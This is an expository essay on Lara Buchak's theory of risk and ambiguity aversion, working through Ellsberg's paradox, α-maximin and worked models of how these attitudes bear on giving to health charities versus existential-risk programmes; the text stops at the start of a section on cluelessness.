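# Lara Buchak on ambiguity aversion and deep uncertainty about the long-term future

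## Risk, ambiguity and the Ellsberg paradox

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. Its standard rule assumes that the chooser can put a number on every probability that matters to her, and often she can't. A donor can estimate fairly closely what another hundred malaria nets will do, because nets have a long record, but nobody has comparable figures for how far a campaign against nuclear weapons lowers the chance of nuclear war. Philosophers and economists use *ambiguity* for cases like the nuclear one, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain, and *risk* for cases where the probabilities are known, or at least sharp, and only the outcome is uncertain.

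Lara Buchak is a philosopher at Princeton University, best known for the theory of rational risk-taking in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her main text on ambiguity is *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), which began as the Derek Parfit Memorial Lecture in Oxford in 2019. She surveys the theories behind it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

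### Expected utility and the weight of a chance

The standard rule is to maximise expected utility (EU). Buchak explains it with a trip to the beach. The day may turn out cold, warm or hot, and the trip is worth 2 if it is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. These numbers are utilities. They measure how good each outcome is for the purposes of the choice, so when the choice is about charity they measure how much good there is overall. Suppose the person deciding puts the probability of cold at 0.2 and the probabilities of warm and hot at 0.4 each. The expected utility of the trip is the average of its possible utilities, each counting in proportion to its probability:

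EU(beach) = (0.2 × 2) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 6) = 4

If an act g yields outcome xᵢ in event Eᵢ, its expected utility is EU(g) = Σ p(Eᵢ)u(xᵢ), where p is probability and u is utility. On the classical view, a rational person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

Buchak's own theory starts from a rearranged sum that also gives 4. It divides the trip's value into three levels instead of three outcomes. The trip is certain to bring at least 2, with a 0.8 chance (warm or hot) of 1 more and a 0.4 chance (hot) of another 3 on top of that. So the trip is worth 2 + (0.8 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 4. Rearranging the sum makes it easier to see the classical view's assumption that an improvement with probability 0.4 must count for exactly 0.4 of its size.

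Buchak rejects that assumption. Someone who cares a lot about how things go if they go badly, and less about how they go if they go well, might let the 0.8 chance count for only 0.64 and the 0.4 chance for only 0.16. A *risk function* r describes this attitude by turning the probability of reaching a level into the weight that the level receives; in this example r(p) = p². The value of an act is then its risk-weighted expected utility (REU):

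REU(g) = u(x₁) + Σ r(qᵢ)[u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summing from i = 2 to n

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, xₙ is the best, and qᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. For the beach this gives 2 + (0.64 × 1) + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12. Buchak requires only that r be 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and that it not fall as the probability rises. If r is convex, like p², worse outcomes get more weight than their probability, and she calls the person *risk-avoidant*. If r is concave, the person is risk-inclined. With r(p) = √p, for example, the beach is worth about 4.79. If r(p) = p, REU is the same as EU.

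Economists usually explain caution by saying that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Buchak thinks this explanation conflates two attitudes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, she describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting something. Only the first drinker has a utility function that flattens out; the second is cautious because of a convex r. On Buchak's view, which r to have is up to the individual. In a short account of her book *Risk and Rationality*, she describes the choice as a trade-off between the virtues of prudence and venturesomeness.

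The best-known evidence that people weigh chances in some such way is the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. EU cannot accommodate both preferences, whatever utilities are assigned to the three sums, but REU can. Let nothing have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility 2, with r(p) = p² again. The 10% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. The certain $1 million is worth 1, slightly more than the lottery with the 1% chance of nothing, which is worth 0.9901.

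Every outcome in Allais's lotteries has a stated probability. In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published a puzzle in which some of the probabilities are not given.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
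|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| f₂ | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f₃ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| f₄ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose f₁ over f₂, and most choose f₄ over f₃. In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. That chance is 1/3 for f₁ and 2/3 for f₄, whereas it could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for f₂ and from 1/3 to 1 for f₃.

A suspicion that there are few black balls doesn't explain both choices. It would explain why these people take f₁ over f₂, but it would also give them a reason to take f₃ over f₄, since f₃ loses only on black. To show this algebraically, let b be the probability that the ball is black, and set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100 at 1, so that the EU of a bet is the probability of winning it.

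- Preferring f₁ to f₂ requires 1/3 > b.
- Preferring f₄ to f₃ requires 2/3 > 1 − b, which means b > 1/3.

No number is both below and above 1/3. Changing the utilities doesn't help, because the same two inequalities follow as long as $100 is better than $0. The choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, an axiom of the classical theory. Under this principle, if two acts have the same result in some event, that result should not affect which act one prefers. The bets f₁ and f₂ both pay nothing on yellow. If both pay $100 on yellow instead, they become f₃ and f₄, yet this shared change leads most people to switch from betting on red to betting on black.

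REU can accommodate the Allais preferences, but not the Ellsberg preferences so long as the probabilities stay sharp. With the same utilities, the REU of each bet is r applied to the chance of winning. Preferring f₁ to f₂ requires r(1/3) > r(b), and preferring f₄ to f₃ requires r(2/3) > r(1 − b). Since r rises with probability, these inequalities again require both b < 1/3 and b > 1/3. This holds whatever the shape of r, because when two bets offer the same pair of prizes, a risk function can shrink or stretch the chances of winning but can't reverse their order.

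Wakker (2006) writes in *Uncertainty* that the Allais paradox calls for a generalisation of expected utility, whereas the Ellsberg paradox reveals a more fundamental difficulty, because no assignment of subjective probabilities fits what people do. The sharp probabilities in Buchak's REU follow from its axioms, one of which serves to fix a unique probability function.

In *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), Bradley and Stefánsson count it against REU that it doesn't account for Ellsberg's choices. In their example, a person can bet on heads with either of two coins. She knows that one coin is fair. The other has two heads or two tails, and she has no idea which. She is equally confident of heads in both cases, but she will pay more for the bet on the fair coin, and REU gives both bets the same value. Bradley and Stefánsson would like a single theory to cover both Allais and Ellsberg, but they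 grant that Buchak never meant REU to cover Ellsberg's choices and that some readers will think it a merit to keep the two paradoxes apart. Buchak's position is in effect that caution about bad outcomes differs from caution about unknown chances, and that a theory that allows for both needs a second attitude besides r.

### When the evidence does not fix a number

Ellsberg's urn is artificial, but Buchak's survey gives two other motives for doing without sharp probabilities. One is that the evidence may support a particular probability only weakly. For example, a woman may bet on any of three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and knows that they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better, but not which one. Her information doesn't favor either player in any of the matches, so presumably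 she should give each an even chance. It still seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first match.

The remaining motive is a more radical doubt about whether there is a precise probability at all. In an example from Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. The evidence seems too thin to settle on 0.3 rather than 0.4 as the probability that the next item will be toothpaste. Elga nonetheless opposes ambiguity aversion. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that it exposes people to trades that cost them something for no gain.

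Scientists often report their results in a way that fits Buchak's view. She observes that if three plausible climate models give different probabilities for a drastic rise in sea level, climate scientists generally publish all three figures, or the interval they span, rather than the average.

### Sets of probabilities and α-maximin

Buchak represents such a state of mind with a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Suppose the forecasters disagree about the weather at the beach. The most optimistic function, p₁, assigns 0.1 to cold, 0.3 to warm and 0.6 to hot. The most pessimistic, p₂, assigns 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The set contains both functions and every mixture of the two, including the function from the original example (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which is halfway between them.

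Giving each kind of weather an interval instead, such as 0.1 to 0.3 for cold, 0.3 to 0.5 for warm and 0.2 to 0.6 for hot, would lose information. In every mixture of p₁ and p₂, warm is exactly 0.2 more probable than cold, which can't be recovered from the three intervals. The loss matters in Ellsberg's urn. Black and yellow each have the interval from 0 to 2/3, but these intervals leave out a fact that the set preserves, which is that the two probabilities always add up to 2/3. This is why f₄ is not ambiguous.

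Each function in the set gives the trip an expected utility. On p₁ it is 4.7 and on p₂ it is 3.3, with the mixtures in between. A person now needs some way of getting from this range to a decision. The rule Buchak uses is α-maximin (economists also call it the Hurwicz criterion, after Leonid Hurwicz), which takes a weighted average of the two ends:

α-maximin(g) = α × (highest EU of g) + (1 − α) × (lowest EU of g)

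The number α, between 0 and 1, describes the person's attitude to ambiguity. If α is below 0.5, she is *ambiguity-averse*, because she values the act nearer to its lowest expected utility than to its highest. If α is above 0.5, she is ambiguity-seeking, and at 0.5 she is neutral. With α = 0.25, the trip to the beach is worth (0.25 × 4.7) + (0.75 × 3.3) = 3.65. A neutral person values it at 4, as she would if she had adopted the halfway function.

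The same rule makes sense of Ellsberg's bets. The set contains every probability function that gives red a probability of 1/3, so black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Lowest EU | Highest EU | Value | Value if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| f₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 2α/3 | 1/6 |
| f₃ | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 + 2α/3 | 1/2 |
| f₄ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The bet f₁ beats f₂, and f₄ beats f₃, exactly when α is below 0.5, so anyone who is ambiguity-averse in Buchak's sense makes both of the common choices. The choices no longer contradict each other, because such a person doesn't have to use the same probability of black in both comparisons. She gives more weight to the probabilities that are worse for the bet she is evaluating. With α = 0.25, for example, she values f₂ as if black had probability 1/6, and f₃ as if black had probability 1/2.

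Some theorists set α at 0, judging every act by its lowest expected utility alone, which also yields Ellsberg's choices. Buchak finds this rule too pessimistic, and Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, reports a standard complaint that shows the problem. If an urn holds black and white balls in wholly unknown proportions, the worst case is that it contains no black ball, so under this rule a bet on black is worth nothing. A person with α = 0 would therefore rather bet on black from an urn that she knows holds one black ball and 99 white ones. At α = 0.25 she would prefer the unknown urn by a wide margin.

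Authors differ on whether α is the weight on the best case or the worst. Buchak puts it on the best case and Hill on the worst, so an α of 0.25 is cautious in her version but adventurous in his. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Buchak calls α a level of pessimism, although in the formula that follows, a higher α means more optimism.

Buchak uses α-maximin because philosophers seem to know it best, and she warns readers not to take this as an endorsement. Choquet expected utility, which the economist David Schmeidler developed in the 1980s, gives every event a weight, but the weight of a combined event need not equal the sum of the weights of its parts (black and yellow might weigh 1/9 each, and "black or yellow" 2/3). It is equivalent to α-maximin for acts with only two possible outcomes. Maximality permits an act unless some single alternative is better on every probability function in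 the set. It therefore allows Ellsberg's choices but doesn't explain why most people make them. It becomes important for questions about the very long-run effects of our acts.

### Two attitudes in one calculation

Risk-avoidance and ambiguity aversion both look like pessimism, and either can lead a person to focus on the worst case. Buchak distinguishes between them: a person's attitude to risk determines how much a consequence should count when its probability is given, while her attitude to ambiguity determines what to do when she isn't sure what the probability is. In a companion article, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak draws the same line between giving more attention to bad scenarios, even ones with sharp probabilities, and deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable. The two attitudes are independent, so a person can have any combination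 of them.

To combine them, Buchak puts REU in place of EU inside α-maximin. The person works out the REU of the act on each probability function in her set, then gives weight α to the highest result and 1 − α to the lowest. Take the beach once more, with r(p) = p². On p₁ there is a 0.9 chance of at least warm weather and a 0.6 chance of hot, so the REU is 2 + 0.81 + (0.36 × 3) = 3.89. On p₂ those chances are 0.7 and 0.2, and the REU is 2 + 0.49 + (0.04 × 3) = 2.61. With α = 0.25 the trip is worth 2.93. Other pairs of attitudes give other values for the same trip:

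| | α = 0.25 (ambiguity-averse) | α = 0.5 (neutral) | α = 0.75 (ambiguity-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p (risk-inclined) | 4.45 | 4.73 | 5.00 |
| r(p) = p (as in EU) | 3.65 | 4.00 | 4.35 |
| r(p) = p² (risk-avoidant) | 2.93 | 3.25 | 3.57 |

A person can thus be both risk-inclined and ambiguity-averse, and value the trip at 4.45, above its plain expected utility of 4. She hopes for hot weather more than the odds justify, but distrusts the forecasters who predict it.

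Attitudes to risk and ambiguity can be independent and still interact in their effect on a person's choices, as in the urn example. With r(p) = p², the bet f₁ is worth r(1/3) = 1/9. The bet f₂ ranges from 0 to r(2/3) = 4/9, so it is worth 4α/9. f₁ is therefore worth more only if α is below 0.25, whereas before α only had to be below 0.5. A risk-avoidant person with α = 0.3 is ambiguity-averse by Buchak's definition but bets on black rather than red. This is because her risk avoidance reduces the value of the known 1/3 chance by two-thirds, but the value of the best case for black by only one-third. Inferring a person's attitude to ambiguity from her bets therefore requires knowing her attitude to risk as well.

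## Reducing existential risk or improving health: what ambiguity changes

In 2019, Buchak gave a lecture titled *Should Effective Altruism Focus on Global Health or Existential Threats?* Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with what they give, and an existential threat is one that could end humanity or do comparable damage. In her abstract, Buchak pointed out that health programmes are very likely to make a fairly small difference, while programmes against existential threats have a low probability of making an enormous one. It is also hard to estimate how probable the threats are, or how likely a programme is to reduce them. In the *Utilitas* article, she uses a small model to work out how attitudes to risk and ambiguity affect the choice between the two.

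### Three kinds of programme

A *steady increase programme* is nearly certain to do a small amount of good. Buchak's examples are the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated nets, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in need. *Existential insurance* lowers the small probability of a massively bad event, or makes the event less bad if it happens. Her examples are the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and a campaign for better precautions against pandemics. An *existential lottery* raises the small probability of a massively good event. Her examples are SpaceX's plan to settle Mars and the transhumanist project of extending individual lives indefinitely. "Good" and "bad" are relative in these definitions, so an event is massively bad if it is much worse than most of the other things that might happen.

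In the model, the bad event (say, nuclear war) has utility −100, the good event (say, the settlement of other galaxies) has utility 100, and the neutral event, in which neither happens, has utility 0. Their probabilities in the status quo are p(B), p(G) and p(N). A donation can change the status quo in one of three ways:

| | Bad event | Neutral event | Good event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | −100, with p(B) | 0, with p(N) | 100, with p(G) |
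| Steady increase | −100, with p(B) | 1/p(N), with p(N) | 100, with p(G) |
| Insurance | −100, with p(B) − 0.01 | 0, with p(N) + 0.01 | 100, with p(G) |
| Lottery | −100, with p(B) | 0, with p(N) − 0.01 | 100, with p(G) + 0.01 |

Each programme adds exactly 1 to the expected utility of the status quo, so someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between the three. The steady programme adds slightly more than 1 in the neutral event, which is nearly certain. Insurance turns −100 into 0 with probability 0.01, and the lottery turns 0 into 100 with probability 0.01. Buchak chose the numbers for ease of reading; real programmes involve far larger utilities and far smaller changes in probability.

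### Risk avoidance favours insurance

A risk-avoidant donor who can add 1 unit of expected utility prefers to add it where outcomes are worst. She therefore ranks insurance first, the steady programme second and the lottery last. A risk-inclined donor ranks them in the reverse order.

Buchak leaves p(B) and p(G) open. To illustrate the effect, suppose both are 0.05 and r(p) = p². Insurance raises the chance of escaping the bad event from 0.95 to 0.96. The weight on escaping it rises from 0.9025 to 0.9216, so the improvement counts for 0.0191 instead of 0.01, and insurance is worth 1.91. The lottery raises the chance of the good event from 0.05 to 0.06, but the weight on that event rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0036, so the lottery is worth 0.11. The steady programme is worth 1.00. With the risk-inclined r(p) = √p, the lottery is worth 2.13, the steady programme 0.83 and insurance 0.51.

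The ranking doesn't depend on these figures. The steady programme is a *mean-preserving spread* of insurance, which means it moves outcomes from the middle towards the extremes while keeping the average the same. The lottery is a mean-preserving spread of the steady programme. Anyone with a strictly convex r dislikes such spreads.

Buchak notes an exception for a donor who looks only at the worst case. In the model, the steady programme does nothing for people if the bad event occurs, but if it added 1 in every event, including nuclear war, it would improve even the worst outcome. Insurance usually leaves some chance of that outcome and makes it no better, so this donor would choose the steady programme. The result requires an extreme attitude, since with the probabilities above and r(p) = pᵏ, k would have to exceed 102.

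On Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, Buchak agreed that a rational person may give very heavy weight to even a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. She also said that the usual argument for going by averages, that losses and gains even out over many rounds, does not apply to a choice made only once. Her examples were jobs and marriages, but nuclear war is among the clearest cases of a gamble that can't be repeated. She also noted that people tend to buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A donor who similarly gives extra weight to both the worst and the best outcomes could rank the steady programme below both existential ones.

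### Ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme

So far the donor has known that her money changes the probability by 0.01. For a campaign against nuclear weapons this is unrealistic, so Buchak replaces the figure with a range from 0.01 − s to 0.01 + s, where s is at most 0.01. If e is the true change, insurance adds 100e to expected utility. The highest value is 1 + 100s and the lowest is 1 − 100s. For a donor who uses α-maximin, insurance is therefore worth:

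α(1 + 100s) + (1 − α)(1 − 100s) = 1 + (2α − 1)(100s)

If α is below 0.5, the second term is negative and insurance is worth less than 1. With α = 0.25 and s = 0.005, insurance is worth 0.75, while the steady programme is still worth 1. With s = 0.01, which means the donation might achieve nothing, insurance is worth 0.5.

The lottery has the same value as insurance at every α and s, because expected utility gives 100 units the same weight at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Ambiguity aversion by itself therefore gives no reason to prefer preventing a nuclear war to settling Mars. If nobody has any idea what a donation to SpaceX achieves, while experts have some idea what a donation to arms control achieves, an ambiguity-averse donor will prefer arms control, but only because she knows more about it.

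Combining the two attitudes gives nine types of donor:

| | Risk-avoidant | Risk-neutral | Risk-inclined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse | Lottery last; insurance or steady first | Steady first; the others tie | Insurance last; lottery or steady first |
| Ambiguity-neutral | Insurance, steady, lottery | All tie | Lottery, steady, insurance |
| Ambiguity-seeking | Insurance first; steady or lottery last | Steady last; the others tie | Lottery first; steady or insurance last |

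The steady programme can rank above both existential programmes only in the top row. Buchak calls this surprising, and it does go against the common thought that cautious people should give to malaria nets because nets are a safe bet. If the probabilities are sharp and the averages equal, a donor who is cautious about risk should buy insurance. She can justify preferring the nets only if she is also cautious about unknown probabilities.

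In the top left cell, which describes a donor who is cautious in both ways, the two attitudes pull against each other. To see how the balance can tip, take the earlier illustration again, with p(B) = p(G) = 0.05 and r(p) = p², and add α = 0.25. These are the gains over the status quo:

| Change in probability | Insurance | Steady increase | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.01 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
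| Between 0.005 and 0.015 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Between 0 and 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

In the middle row, insurance is worth 0.9525 at worst and 2.8725 at best, so its value a quarter of the way from worst to best is 1.43. In the last row, it is worth 0 at worst and 3.84 at best, so the same calculation gives 0.96 and the steady programme moves into first place. It ranks first only when s is above about 0.0096, close to the widest range the model allows. A slightly less pessimistic donor, with α = 0.3, would still choose insurance in the last row, at a value of 1.15. On these figures, ambiguity aversion outweighs ordinary risk avoidance only when there is a lot of ambiguity and the donor is strongly averse to it.

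All of this assumes that the donor cares about how the world goes overall. Some donors care instead about the difference their own money makes, which Buchak observes amounts to treating the status quo as certain. For such a donor, insurance is a 0.01 chance of adding 100 and a 0.99 chance of adding nothing. With r(p) = p², the insurance and the lottery are each worth only 0.01 to her, while the nets are worth about 1, so the common thought about nets is right in her case. But she would also pass up a reduction in the risk of nuclear war mainly because she probably wouldn't be the one who prevented it, which is an odd priority if the aim is to do good.

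### How much depends on the assumptions

Buchak makes the averages equal to isolate the two attitudes, and she grants that real programmes' averages won't be so close. When the averages differ, her rankings show only which way each attitude shifts the comparison.

The degree of ambiguity aversion matters a great deal here. If the effect of a programme may be anything from zero to twice the central estimate, α-maximin multiplies its expected gain by 2α. At α = 0.25 the gain is halved, so insurance still ranks higher than nets if its expected utility is more than twice as large. Longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future, claim a far greater advantage than that. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, builds a model on their assumptions in which a large donation against extinction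 adds about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation. Spending the same money on saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 years. For ambiguity aversion to cancel this advantage, α would have to be below 0.000004.

One way to resist this conclusion without such an extreme α is to dispute the billion years. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that the long-run case for reducing extinction risk relies on an assumption about the global population. The other way is to widen the range of possible effects to include harm. Buchak's limit on s allows for a useless donation but not a harmful one. If a disarmament campaign might do anything from reducing the probability of war by 0.03 to increasing it by 0.01, its average is still 1 unit of expected utility, but its value at α = 0.25 is zero.

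The model also works only with finite utilities. Buchak mentions Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, as another sort of existential lottery. If the good event had infinite utility, a 0.01 chance and a 0.02 chance of it would both have infinite expected utility, and we could no longer use the model to compare programmes by their averages.

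Another assumption is about what makes an outcome good. Nuclear war is massively worse than the status quo, in which people already live in poverty and die early, only if one adds up the losses of everyone it would affect. Buchak says that this rests on a particular aggregative theory of the good. Contractualists ask whether an act can be justified to each affected person individually, so they don't have to accept adding up losses in this way. According to the summary in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, Bob Fischer argues that on a contractualist view the surest health work beats work on existential risk, even when the health work has lower expected value. A donor who accepts this has a reason to choose nets that is unrelated to ambiguity.

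Finally, the benefit of nets is also somewhat uncertain. Buchak cites 2022 estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which put the cost of preventing one death with nets at between $2,676 and $7,458. In a footnote she acknowledges that some of the data consists of best guesses or averages and that the programmes may have indirect effects, but she sets these worries aside. They affect her result, because ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme only to the extent that its effects are better known. If its gain could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, a donor with α = 0.25 would value it at 0.75, the same as insurance with s = 0.005.

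### Is preventing extinction a form of insurance?

Buchak's examples of insurance are programmes against nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that a risk-avoidant person should want to prevent human extinction. Pettigrew argues that such a person may have reason to want the opposite. Survival is "a kind of gamble", as Mogensen (2024) puts it in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, and the worst outcome is a long future full of misery.

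Pettigrew imagines a choice between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. Either way, the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. He measures value in years of extremely happy life and considers four futures. The last column of the table gives the weight that each future receives in the status quo if r(p) = p^1.5:

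| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth of the weight. A donation to the Happy Future Fund makes both more probable, and for this donor the added misery counts for more than the added happiness. She therefore ranks the Quiet End Foundation above doing nothing, and doing nothing above the Happy Future Fund. Her attitude to risk isn't unusual. She would value a 50% chance of 100 units at about 35. On these figures, the ranking reverses once the exponent passes about 1.41.

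Pettigrew finds that for exponents of 1.5 and above, the result holds whatever the probability of extinction. It is more sensitive to other changes. If the money also improves the odds of a good future given survival, a fairly small improvement is enough for a donor with an exponent of 1.5 to favour the Happy Future Fund, though more risk-avoidant donors need a larger one. If art and science made the happy future three times as valuable, that donor would also favour survival. The probability of misery matters too, though nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in 10 million from one in 200 million. At the lower probability, donors with exponents of 1.5 and 2 would favour survival, because the benefit of making the mediocre future more likely would exceed the harm of the added misery.

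Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He is agnostic in the 2022 paper about what to conclude, and in the abstract of the 2024 version he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

In Buchak's terms, preventing extinction is close to a lottery ticket in Pettigrew's model. The model gives extinction a value slightly above zero, so it isn't a massively bad event. On a scale that runs to 10¹⁹ in both directions, that value is hardly distinguishable from the value of the mediocre future that will almost certainly happen otherwise. Nearly all the expected value of preventing extinction comes from a wonderful future that is very unlikely. In this model, a programme counts as insurance if it makes the miserable future less likely.

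Whether preventing extinction is more like insurance or a lottery thus depends on what one expects if humanity survives. Suppose that a long happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a long miserable future −100, and that happiness is always 90 times as probable as misery. A programme shifts 0.01 of probability from extinction to the other two outcomes, in the same ratio, for an expected gain of about 0.98. A donor with r(p) = p² values the programme at 1.77 if the happy future already has probability 0.9, but at only 0.17 if it has probability 0.09. In the first case the programme is like insurance against a disaster, and in the second it is like a lottery ticket with a small chance of a big prize. A nuclear war or a pandemic would also cause enormous suffering to people alive now, which Pettigrew leaves out by making extinction painless. Including that suffering brings Buchak's own examples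 closer to insurance.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very risk-avoidant person need not work for extinction. She could work directly against the things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war. Whatever her attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from miserable futures to happy or middling ones is better than shifting it to extinction. They also doubt that extinction could be brought about peacefully. Not everyone would voluntarily stop having children, so hastening extinction would plausibly require war, engineered disease or something similar, which would make a miserable future more likely for any survivors. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, lend some support to the direct approach. They reject the view that most futures are either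 nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, and argue that people can also shape the long run by influencing which values and institutions become locked in.

These replies weaken the practical case for extinction, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another odd result in the risk-weighted rule. Imagine two inhabited planets, ours and one we can't yet reach. There is a 0.7 probability that civilisation on both becomes a utopia, worth 100 per planet, and a 0.3 probability that it becomes a dystopia, worth −100 per planet. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on each planet is worth −2, so a risk-avoidant person would prefer both planets to be extinct. If humanity waits before ending itself, there is a 50% chance that it will learn how to reach the other planet and end civilisation there as well. Yet the rule values ending humanity now at −2 and waiting at −15.5, even though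 waiting might remove a gamble that she considers unacceptable. Waiting is worth less because the added chance of extinction on the other planet reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia.

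## Unknown long-run effects, hedging and cluelessness

A donor who doesn't know which of two charities works better may want to give something to both. Expected utility theory gives her no reason to if each $100 does as much good as the last, because the charity that deserves her first $100 also deserves her second. Buchak shows that caution about ambiguity can sometimes justify splitting a gift. Her explanation also helps with the harder problem that a gift's effects over thousands of years may matter far more than the effects anyone has measured.

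### Splitting a gift

In Buchak's example, a donor has $200. She can give it all to charity A, all to charity B, or $100 to each. Every $100 to A adds 2 units of good if event E occurs and 1 unit if it doesn't, and the same goes for charity B and event F. For now, the status quo contains neither risk nor ambiguity. The expected gains are:

- All to A: 2 + 2p(E)
- All to B: 2 + 2p(F)
- $100 to each: 2 + p(E) + p(F)

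Splitting the donation always produces a gain halfway between those of the other two options, so it can't beat both. A risk-avoidant donor may still prefer it. If the charities are equally likely to succeed but don't always succeed or fail together, splitting makes the middle gain of 3 more likely and the extremes of 2 and 4 less likely.

Suppose that each charity's chance of success is either 0.25 or 0.75, and nobody knows which. Giving everything to one charity then has an expected utility of either 2.5 or 3.5, which is worth 2.75 to a donor with α = 0.25. The value of splitting the money depends on how the two chances are related. Suppose the charities fund rival lines of research on Alzheimer's disease, based on opposing scientific models, so that one charity has a 0.75 chance and the other 0.25, whichever model is right. The two chances then add up to 1 on every probability function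 in the donor's set, so the split is worth 3 on all of them and the ambiguity is gone. If the chances could instead be both low or both high, the expected utility of the split would range from 2.5 to 3.5, and the split would be worth 2.75, the same as giving everything to one charity.

Splitting therefore reduces ambiguity only when, as Buchak puts it, the probabilities constrain each other. When they do, an ambiguity-averse donor may split her gift between charities that aren't equally good. If B's chances were 0.15 and 0.65 instead, giving everything to B would be worth only 2.55, but the split would be worth 2.9, still more than giving everything to A.

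### Ambiguity in the status quo

Other people's donations can change this advice. Suppose they have already given $400 to A and nothing to B, and the two chances again add up to 1. An ambiguity-averse donor who cares about the total good should now give the whole $200 to B, to hedge the others' bet on A. With α = 0.25, the combined donations are worth 8.75 if she does this, compared with 8.5 if she splits her gift and 8.25 if she gives it all to A.

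Buchak notes that a gift can also offset existing ambiguity. Suppose the probability of a pandemic with utility −100 is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.09, and the utility is otherwise 0. The expected utility of the status quo is then between −9 and −1, which a donor with α = 0.25 values at −7. Removing the threat would be worth 7 to her, but only 5 to someone who used the midpoint of the range. Ambiguity aversion counts in favour of reducing the threat here because the threat's probability is ambiguous, whereas it counted against the programme in Buchak's model of existential insurance, where the ambiguity was about how much the programme would achieve.

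No donation removes such a threat, but one that cut its probability by a hundredth, whatever that probability is, would be worth 0.07 to this donor and 0.05 at the midpoint. If the same money spent on malaria nets were certain to add 0.06, her ambiguity aversion would lead her to choose the pandemic programme instead. This preference depends on the programme doing most good under the probability functions on which the threat is greatest. A programme that lowered the probability by 0.0005 on every function would be worth 0.05 whatever the donor's α.

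In practice, both the threat and the remedy are likely to be ambiguous. Suppose the programme might cut the probability by anything from zero to a fiftieth, whatever the size of the threat. The lowest expected utility stays at −9, because in the worst case the pandemic is fairly probable and the programme does nothing. The highest rises only from −1 to −0.98, so the gift is worth 0.005 at α = 0.25, a tenth of its value at the midpoint. Ambiguity aversion can favour reducing existential risk, but only if donors understand the remedy well enough.

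Economists have found a similar effect in climate policy. In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2013), Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal added scientific ambiguity to DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy. Instead of α-maximin they used a "smooth" rule, which takes account of every probability function in the set, not just the two extremes. They found that the value of cutting emissions rises with ambiguity aversion, in some plausible cases by a large amount.

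### Simple and complex cluelessness

In these examples, the donor at least knows the range of each probability. But she may not know whether her gift will make the distant future better or worse. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*. Buchak doesn't discuss it by name in the *Utilitas* article, so the comparisons with α-maximin below apply her framework to a problem that others have raised.

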